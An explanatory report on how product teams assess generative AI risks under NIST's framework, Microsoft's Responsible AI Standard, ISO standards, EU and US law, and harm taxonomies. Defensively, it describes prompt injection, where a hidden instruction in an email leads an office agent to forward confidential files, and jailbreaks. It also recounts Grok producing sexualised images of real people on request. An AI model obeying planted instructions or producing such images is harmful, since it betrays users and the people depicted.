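# Risk assessment for generative AI products: how product teams map, measure and mitigate harms

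## What are product teams asked to do?

Risk assessment for generative AI products means finding out how a product could hurt people, how often it would do so, and what to change before and after release. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Many companies that sell it now assign risk assessment to the product team, the engineers, designers and managers who build one application or feature and are responsible for assessing it. The team records its findings, and reviewers elsewhere in the company read them before release. Some laws also require parts of this work, but much of the vocabulary comes from a voluntary framework that a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in January 2023.

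### One model, two products

A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. A generative AI application is a product that combines one or more models with filters, instructions, data sources and an interface. People rarely use a model directly, so testing the model alone misses much of what will help or hurt them.

Suppose two products use the same text model. One is an office agent that reads a worker's email and sends replies. A stranger could hide an instruction in an incoming message, and the agent might follow it and forward confidential files. The other product answers health questions. A user might mention calf pain but not last week's long-haul flight, and a reassuring answer could keep someone with a blood clot from seeing a doctor. The risks differ because of what each product can access, who is asking, and what they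 do with the answer.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's annual account of its own programme, describes how its teams identified different risks for two products. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that acts across a user's Microsoft 365 account, the main worries were jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety measures), instructions hidden in outside content, harmful output, and poor accuracy or robustness. For Copilot Health, the team worried about answers that had no credible medical source or were given without enough knowledge of the user's situation.

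NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns that a company deploying a pre-trained model may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer did not see. The developer often has no information about how customers will use the system. Someone therefore has to assess the finished product, and the product team is closest to it.

### Harm, risk and what remains

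Harm is damage to a person, group, organisation or society; NIST also counts damage to the environment and the planet. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but does not specify how to combine the two.

A rare fault can still be a priority if many people use the product or the harm is severe. Microsoft says people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products. If one answer in 100,000 were dangerously wrong (an invented rate, for illustration), there would be more than 500 dangerous answers every day. NIST calls for the most urgent attention to anything that could cause serious injury or death.

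A mitigation is a change to the model, the application or the conditions of use that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. For example, Copilot Cowork prompts the user for approval before sending or altering anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also alerts the user when it detects possible hidden instructions. Attacks it fails to detect are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation.

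NIST wants companies to document residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, partly because it falls on users and other affected people, and partly because writing it down makes a company think through what it is about to release. NIST does not ask companies to eliminate all risk, and argues that trying to do so can divert effort from serious problems. It also does not set the level of risk a company may accept. I think this is the framework's largest gap as a safeguard, because two companies could both follow it faithfully and release products that differ greatly in safety.

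### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST expects most organisations to start with govern, move on to map, and then measure or manage, but it doesn't treat the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

The Govern function produces a policy that sets out who makes decisions, who is accountable for them, how much risk the organisation will accept, and how it tracks and retires its AI systems. Govern covers the whole organisation, whereas teams carry out the other three functions on a particular system.

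In the Map stage, the team produces a ranked list of risks. It first records what the product is for, who will use it and where, which laws apply, and which components come from other companies. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on similar systems, public incident reports and the views of outsiders. NIST expects the team to know enough by this point to make an initial decision about whether to build the product. At Microsoft, the work starts with an impact assessment, a written record of a system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned mitigations.

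In the Measure function, the team tests the most significant risks on its list first, under conditions close to real use. NIST also asks the team to record any risk it will not or cannot measure, so that no one mistakes an untested risk for a small one. People other than the system's front-line developers should take part in regular assessments. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes the aim of measurement as finding out how often an application generates a given kind of bad content and how well the mitigations prevent it.

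Under Manage, product teams mitigate risks and decide whether to release the product. Microsoft lists filters on prompts and outputs, interfaces that encourage people to check what the AI wrote, monitoring after release, and technical means of rolling an application back. If the risk is unacceptable, NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk.

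Copilot Health gives an idea of what these outputs look like for one product:

| Function | Output | Copilot Health |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A policy | Company rules called for an extra review because of the sensitive subject |
| Map | A ranked list of risks | Answers without credible sources; answers without enough context |
| Measure | Test results | Automated tests that clinicians helped design; assessments by over 250 clinicians and by members of the public; red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) |
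| Manage | A mitigation and a release decision | Harvard Health answer cards for over 500 common conditions and treatments; follow-up questions; release to selected US adults in May 2026 |

Microsoft describes these tests in its case study but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how well the product did.

The cycle repeats because each mitigation changes the product under test. Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 went through it several times before its launch in autumn 2025. The team first tested the raw model and got some harmful images. It turned on filters for prompts and images, attacked the filtered version with its own collection of hostile prompts, added more detectors, and tested again on a public benchmark. A separate child safety review then found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the prompt didn't mention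 them. The team made the filter more sensitive, which Microsoft acknowledges also blocked some harmless requests.

The process continues after release. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks in real use, and that some risks stay latent and grow as a system changes. Microsoft therefore favours releasing to a small group first and widening access in phases, so that early users can show the team problems its tests missed.

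NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now use as a name for all AI. The announcement's illustration still shows govern, map, measure and manage.

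### How Microsoft made it a duty

NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST concedes that using it will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. A product team has to follow it only if someone with authority over the team adopts it. Microsoft did this through an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The first version dates from 2019, before NIST's framework existed, and Microsoft updated it in 2022 to reflect new research and its experience of running the programme.

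In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI and aligned them with NIST's four functions. It made them public in the May 2024 report. Under these rules, as Microsoft describes them, a team must map, measure and manage risks before deployment and throughout development. A team that uses a ready-made model must first review what is known about its abilities and limits, then follow the same steps. Experts within the company further review high-impact uses. For applications that Microsoft classes as high-risk, experts from outside the product team do the red teaming.

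Products soon outgrew these rules. During 2024 and 2025, Microsoft issued extra guidance on AI that remembers users, operates a computer or acts with growing independence. In 2026 it rebuilt the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post that accompanied that year's report, explains that when a system can use tools and take actions, a company has to look beyond a single model or application to how models, tools, data and people interact. Microsoft says the new version also brings in policies that used to stand alone.

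The rebuilt Standard has core requirements, which apply to every product, and scenario requirements, which apply only to products with certain capabilities or uses. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether it has any capability or use that calls for extra assessment. Scenario requirements cover, for instance, frontier models, agents, and what Microsoft calls sensitive interactions, which are open-ended conversations with an AI that remembers the user and adapts from one session to the next. Teams that build products for sensitive interactions must use techniques to prevent the AI from behaving like a person, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and add stronger safeguards for young people. This structure lets Microsoft add rules for new kinds of products without changing the core requirements.

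The Standard also distinguishes three layers of technology: models at the bottom, platform services in the middle, and applications at the top. Platform services are the tools developers use to build and run AI products, and applications are where most people encounter AI. Agents can appear at any layer, so Microsoft does not give them a separate one.

The image model MAI-Image-2 shows why the layers need separate treatment. At the model layer, the developers filtered violent and abusive pictures out of the training data. On Foundry, where Microsoft offers the model to outside developers, the team added classifiers that screen requests and images, with stricter filtering for pictures of children. In Bing Image Creator, a consumer application, teams added automated checks on finished images, instructions that steer the model towards caution, and guidance for users on reporting harmful content.

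Finally, the Standard has separate chapters for developers and deployers. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, new in 2026, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its own websites and products. A deployer cannot retrain the product and starts from whatever documentation the developer supplies. The team checks the intended use against Microsoft's restrictions, considers foreseeable misuse, adds mitigations, and records the residual risk and its reasons for going ahead. How this works in practice is hard to judge so far, because the four deployment cases Microsoft published with the chapter all involve its own products, which fall under the Developer Chapter.

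A team can use this structure to find its duties. For example, a team building a companion chatbot with a memory would look in the application layer of the Developer Chapter, then meet the core requirements and those for sensitive interactions.

### Assessing, finding, reducing, preventing

Completing an assessment, finding a risk, reducing it and preventing harm are different achievements, and each needs its own evidence.

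The evidence that a team has completed an assessment is a document or a review on file. Microsoft reports that between July 2025 and June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products before their release. This count doesn't measure how many reviews found a problem or changed a product.

To find a risk, someone has to notice a specific way the product can go wrong. A team can fill in every box on an assessment form with generic dangers and miss the one that matters. People outside the company can also find risks without a form. For instance, researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to reach files without leaving an entry in the audit log, which shows administrators what users have done.

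To show that a mitigation reduces a risk, a team needs to run the same test with and without it. Microsoft reports that Copilot Cowork has "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks it tested, but gives no figures and does not say what it is comparing against. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check how large the improvement is.

Preventing harm is the hardest to show, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the audit-log case, Microsoft fixed the fault and searched more than 90 million security logs. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault or that customers had been harmed. The fault was real, but no one knows whether fixing it prevented an attack.

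## Which rules and standards require a risk assessment?

A product team may have to assess risks because its company follows voluntary guidance, wants a certificate, has made a public promise or must obey a law. These differences matter most when a team finds a serious risk but wants to release the product anyway. NIST cannot penalise a company that ignores its voluntary guidance, but the European Commission can fine a large online platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

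| Source | Who assesses, and when | Must they reduce the risk? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile (guidance) | Any organisation that chooses to, throughout a system's life | No, only advised | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (certifiable standard) | The certified organisation, at planned intervals and after major changes | Yes, to a level it sets itself | A certification body |
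| White House accord (public promise) | Six AI companies, with first steps due by 31 December 2026 | They promise internal controls | Auditors they hire |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (law) | The provider of a high-risk system, before sale and throughout its life | Yes, until the remaining risk is acceptable | Usually the provider, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (law) | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems, before first use | They must plan what to do if harm occurs | A national authority receives the results |
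| EU AI Act, Article 55 (law) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, continuously | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act (law) | Very large platforms and search engines, yearly and before critical new features | Yes | Independent auditors and the Commission |
| UK Online Safety Act (law) | Services where users share content, including before any significant change | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Ofcom, the communications regulator |

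### Guidance: NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST's 2023 framework covers all kinds of AI. Its July 2024 supplement for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, defines twelve risks and suggests actions for dealing with them. Each action has a code that links it to one of the framework's four functions. In MP-1.1-004, "MP" means map, "1.1" is an item in the framework's Map list, and "004" marks the fourth action under that item. Actions are also tagged by risk, so a team worried about information security can find every action with that tag.

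NIST's suggested mapping actions include identifying and documenting "foreseeable illegal uses or applications of the GAI system" that go beyond what the organisation will tolerate (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). They also include "adversarial role-playing exercises, GAI red-teaming, or chaos testing" to find unforeseen ways the system can fail. For measuring, NIST suggests sharing the results of pre-deployment testing with "relevant GAI Actors", such as the people who can approve a release.

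A team applying the Profile to the email agent described earlier might record that criminals could use the agent to write phishing messages. The team would then attack the agent with hidden instructions and pass the results to whoever approves the release. If a risk exceeded the company's tolerance, the team would mitigate, transfer or avoid it. For risks within the tolerance, it would write down the trade-offs behind its decision. NIST also advises companies to set minimum thresholds for release.

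One measuring action in NIST's Profile would help a company see whether its assessments change its products: "Measure the rate at which recommendations from security checks and incidents are implemented." But NIST suggests it only for security, so a team could follow the Profile closely and never count how many recommendations about, say, harmful health advice were implemented.

The Profile's coverage is uneven. NIST built it around the four concerns of a public working group: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). Provenance therefore appears in unexpected places, such as the first two of the six actions for estimating the likelihood and size of each impact. Those two actions won't much help a team working on a health chatbot. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and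 it lists no actions for some parts of the framework.

The 2024 edition of the Profile is still current. NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists no newer generative profile, and its December 2026 announcement does not mention a replacement. A revision could be substantial, though, because the White House's instruction on misinformation and diversity concerns two of the Profile's twelve risks, information integrity and harmful bias.

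Guidance carries more weight when a regulator's examiners use something similar. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework covers risk tiers, testing, documentation and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). A bank's product team can therefore expect examiners, unlike NIST officials, to ask for its records.

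### Standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. To conform, an organisation must define how it assesses risks, compare the results with its own criteria, and choose a treatment for each risk that needs one. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must keep records of this work and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

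An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain which it applies and which it leaves out. A certification body then audits the system. Certificates usually last three years, with a lighter audit each year in between.

Auditors check whether the organisation has a sound process and follows it. They do not certify that a particular chatbot is safe, and the certificate may cover only part of the company. Because the organisation sets its own risk criteria, a company with a high tolerance for harm can pass. Still, certification involves someone outside the company examining its records, which NIST's guidance does not provide.

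ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to carry out an impact assessment, and a team can use it to produce the one that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It recommends recording the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, its data and models, where it will operate, whom it could affect, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures taken in response. It contains only recommendations, so a company cannot be certified for following it.

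### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
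2. estimate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse;
3. add risks that come to light from monitoring after release;
4. adopt measures against them.

The Act requires the provider to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give users information and training. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

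Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mitigate risks as well as document them. It sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and for most high-risk uses the provider checks its own compliance before sale. National authorities can later demand the documentation and order changes. This enforcement power distinguishes Article 9 from NIST's advice, which covers much the same work.

Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They record how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks to those people, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They then notify the national authority. Article 27 does not require them to reduce the risk below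 a stated level. An agency could describe a serious risk, set out a complaints procedure and go ahead, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still stop it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, lists the dates now in force:

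- **2 December 2026:** new prohibitions apply, and generative systems already on the market before August 2026 must meet the rules on marking synthetic content.
- **2 December 2027:** duties apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- **2 August 2028:** duties apply to high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices.

Article 27 covers only uses listed in Annex III, so its start moves to December 2027 with the rest.

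Even then, many generative applications will fall outside the high-risk rules, because the category depends on what a system is for. Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), as well as law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). An agent that drafts office email is in none of these fields. If the company markets the same agent for ranking job applicants, it becomes high-risk, because Annex III also covers employment. A customer who repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants can also take on the provider's duties.

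General chatbots, writing assistants and image generators mostly face transparency rules. Their makers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Those rules don't require anyone to assess how a chatbot's answers might affect users. EU data protection law partly fills this gap by requiring companies to carry out a separate impact assessment before they handle personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

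The Act also regulates the general-purpose models that products are built on. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate EU-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also widened the AI Office's enforcement role.

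A product team that builds on a model covered by Article 55 of the EU AI Act can ask the model's developer for documentation, but the article does not require the team to assess its own application. The Act may therefore require no assessment of a product even when the model inside it has been thoroughly assessed.

### Grok and the duty to assess before release

The Digital Services Act can reach products that the AI Act's high-risk rules miss. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate the risks, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission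 has begun to apply these rules to chatbots. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT in 2026, bringing the number of designated companies to 28.

The most prominent test so far concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it often complied and posted the result publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample. In January X limited image generation to paying users, then announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

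Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service must carry out a new assessment of illegal content before making any significant change to its design or operation. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had done so, whether it had assessed the risks to children, and whether it had taken proper steps to keep illegal images away from users.

The European Commission opened its own inquiry on 26 January. It asked whether X had assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether X had sent the Commission a risk assessment of the new functions before deploying them. In both inquiries, failing to assess the risks could be a breach regardless of any harm the images caused.

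On the European question, the researcher Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. The reports did cover child sexual abuse material. In one, X called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", saying it had the problem under control.

The legal dispute is about whether X's risk assessment had to cover Grok, which comes in three variants. X might argue that it didn't, because the chatbot comes from another company. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to include it either way. This is persuasive for the variant that replies to posts on X, because the images appeared on the platform itself. But the argument comes from one scholar's forthcoming study, and the Commission has not ruled on it.

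According to Vergnolle, the Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. X is contesting a separate €120 million fine in the EU's General Court. The Commission imposed that fine because it considered X's blue checkmarks deceptive, Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools outright from December 2026. Under a ban, regulators don't have to argue over whether a company assessed the risk properly, but a ban covers only harms that lawmakers already know about.

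It is also unclear how much an assessment would have changed. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed and edginess. Such a company could have filed a complete assessment and released the feature anyway. That would have breached the duty to mitigate but not a law that required only a document, which is why such a law would be much weaker.

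### US state laws

The United States has no general federal law that requires these assessments, so the binding duties come mainly from the states.

Colorado went furthest in 2024, when it passed an AI Act requiring organisations that use AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing or health care, to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. A company could defend itself partly by showing that it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, both of which are voluntary. The legislature later postponed the start to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 the state turned to a narrower replacement. A team with customers in Colorado should therefore check the current statute rather than rely on the 2024 text.

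California has several narrower laws. One, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers earning over $500 million a year, which must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the law does not address harms such as a chatbot misleading individual patients. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

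California's privacy regulations are more relevant to ordinary products. Businesses must weigh risks against benefits before they handle personal data in certain sensitive ways, such as using automated systems to make significant decisions. They have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require a general risk assessment. Requiring a specific mitigation leaves a company less room to assess a risk and do nothing, though it covers only the danger that legislators anticipated.

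### The White House accord

The main federal development of 2026 is a promise by six companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia; later reports name SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board.

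The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

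Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies do the same under the Digital Services Act, which is a weakness there too, but a regulator can reject the audit result and impose a fine. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, which would change this comparison substantially.

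Public scrutiny may also be limited. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August 2026 the administration finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it. If the control standards due in January also stay private, outsiders will not know which requirements auditors used to assess a company.

The accord has limited effect on product teams. Microsoft did not sign it, and the December deadlines concern model safety. A team building an application at one of the six companies will have new work only if its employer extends the January control standards to finished products.

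## Which harms must a team consider?

The EU AI Act's three headings of health, safety and fundamental rights are too broad to test directly. Teams therefore work from a risk taxonomy, a list of risk categories that helps them decide what to look for and how to label it. Several taxonomies exist, and a harm with its own category in one may be missing from another.

### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy helps a team think of harms it would otherwise overlook. Engineers building an email agent will probably worry about hidden instructions in incoming messages, but they may not think to check whether the agent writes colder replies to people with foreign names.

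The categories also determine which tests the team runs. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard set of chatbot safety tests developed by MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 categories. A harm without a category has no prompts of its own, so a chatbot could earn a good grade and still cause that harm regularly.

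Shared categories also make it possible to compare products. If one company counts insults as harmful content and another counts only threats, their failure rates don't measure the same thing.

People working from a list of harms may stop looking once they reach the end of it. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) offer a taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, but warn that any such structure can limit practitioners' imagination and draw attention away from other harms.

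### NIST's twelve risks

The twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile are ones that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| NIST's name | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement and hate, and advice to self-harm or break the law |
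| Data Privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal information, including correct guesses about private matters |
| Environmental Impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI Configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
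| Information Integrity | False or misleading content that spreads, by accident or design |
| Information Security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Mainly sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Data, models or software from other companies that nobody has properly checked |

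NIST names some risks after their source, some after the outcome and some after the thing at risk, so the categories overlap. A health chatbot that invents a drug dose is confabulating. If thousands of people share the invented dose online, it is also an information integrity problem. If the error came from a medical database that the team bought without checking, it is a value chain problem as well.

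NIST limited its list to risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024. It left out speculative risks, so the list has no category for an AI that pursues goals of its own. NIST did not apply this rule very strictly. It included chemical and biological weapons, even though the studies it cited had found that language models gave attackers minimal help beyond a search engine. The rule means teams don't have to work on dangers that nobody has observed, but also that the list becomes outdated as systems become more capable.

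Whether bias counts as a harm depends on the definition a team uses. A voice assistant may be useful to everyone but make more mistakes with some accents. NIST notes that it can be hard to choose a baseline in such cases, and it picks examples in which people are worse off than they would be without AI. Shelby and colleagues count the performance gap itself as a harm, so a team that uses their list would have to report the accent problem even if every user benefits from the product.

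### Sorting by effect, cause or content

Shelby and colleagues reviewed computing research and sorted the harms they found by what happens to people:

- **Representational harms** reinforce demeaning beliefs about a group, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women.
- **Allocative harms** deprive people of money, jobs, housing or other opportunities.
- **Quality-of-service harms** occur when a product works worse for some people than for others.
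- **Interpersonal harms** damage relations between people or communities.
- **Social system harms** increase inequality or destabilise society.

NIST puts much of the first three under harmful bias, but each needs a different test. To find representational harm, a team can read what the product writes about different groups. To find allocative harm, it has to follow the decisions people make with the product, such as who gets a job interview. A quality-of-service test compares error rates between groups of users. A team that runs only one of these tests could record "bias" as covered and miss the other two harms. Real cases also often involve more than one kind of harm, and about 80% of the articles in the review described at least two.

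The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much larger. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, reports that it holds 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. It classifies each risk by cause and by domain.

The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the result was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The same harm can need different mitigations depending on its cause. A false news story might come from a propagandist who asked for it, or from a chatbot that got a fact wrong when answering an honest question. Detecting abusive accounts would help with the propagandist but not with the chatbot's mistake.

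The classification by domain has seven headings, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out with their 24 subdomains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The seventh domain contains many of the risks that NIST left out, such as AI systems that act against human goals. It also covers the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. The sixth domain includes the concentration of power and competition between AI developers. A team building a writing assistant can do little about either, so it would have to cut much of the repository before using it.

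A team that finds a risk in the repository still has to work out how to reduce it. The same group, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has also collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents, but its *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found that many of them did not specify which type of risk they were meant to address. NIST's Profile is more helpful here because it tags its actions by risk.

AILuminate, the MLCommons test, sorts by the content of a chatbot's reply. Its 12 categories fall into three groups:

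| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical hazards | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual hazards | Specialized advice (on elections, money, health or law); sexual content |

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Each category of hazard has a rule for deciding whether a reply is acceptable. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. A reply counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. Companies can leave out a contextual hazard that doesn't apply to their product. An adult fiction service might leave out sexual content.

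These rules are much easier to test against than NIST's broad descriptions, but the list is narrower. The benchmark tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. Version 1.1 leaves out bias for this reason, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. A good AILuminate grade is therefore evidence about a chatbot's replies to certain prompts, and a team still needs other evidence about what happens to its users.

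### Microsoft's catalogue and severity scale

Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of legal and policy risks, which its teams use in their required assessments. The company says the catalogue tracks dozens of risks in categories that include security, privacy and psychosocial risks (risks to people's mental health and relationships). Its 2026 report does not include the list, so readers cannot check it for gaps.

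Microsoft does publish a related document, known as the AI bug bar, which its security staff use to sort problems that people report in its AI products. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced it as an extension of the company's existing scale for software flaws. For AI security flaws, Microsoft uses four levels of severity:

| Severity | Example |
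|---|---|
| Critical | A hidden instruction lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything |
| Important | The same attack works only if the user clicks on something |
| Moderate | An attacker can work out whether a confidential record was in the training data |
| Low | An attacker can work out whether a public record was in the training data |

The level depends mainly on what the attacker gains and how sensitive the data is. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

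Microsoft assigns no severity level to harmful content. It lists 11 categories of content problem, including self-harm, hate speech, election integrity and inappropriate language, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Its published scale therefore doesn't distinguish a chatbot that encourages suicide from one that swears. Microsoft may well treat them very differently in practice, since it considers the context of each report, including how detailed the reply was and how the user was interacting with the product.

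The difference exists because security staff can usually establish what an attacker could steal, whereas the damage from a sentence depends on who reads it and their state of mind. But a team still needs some estimate of severity to rank its content risks, and Microsoft's public scale doesn't provide one.

The content list also has no category for emotional dependence, although the internal catalogue covers psychosocial risks. An outside researcher who noticed that users were becoming dependent on a Microsoft chatbot would have to report this under a category that fits badly.

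### One conversation, several labels

A 15-year-old who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for two months might tell it one evening that she feels hopeless. If the chatbot replies that the feeling will pass and that there is no need to worry her parents, then adds that it isn't a doctor, it has given bad advice, because it steers a distressed child away from people who could help.

Each taxonomy has at least one label that fits the conversation. Companies divide up the work differently, so the last column gives only a plausible owner.

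| Taxonomy and label | What the team would test | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Whether replies recommend self-harm | The content filter team |
| NIST: Human-AI Configuration | Whether users come to depend on the chatbot over weeks | Product designers and user researchers |
| MIT, by domain: Overreliance and unsafe use | Whether people rely on the chatbot in a crisis | Product designers and user researchers |
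| AILuminate: Suicide and Self-Harm | Whether a single reply enables, encourages or endorses self-harm | Safety testers, with psychiatrists |
| AILuminate: Specialized Advice | Whether a reply that gives health advice has a disclaimer | Safety testers |
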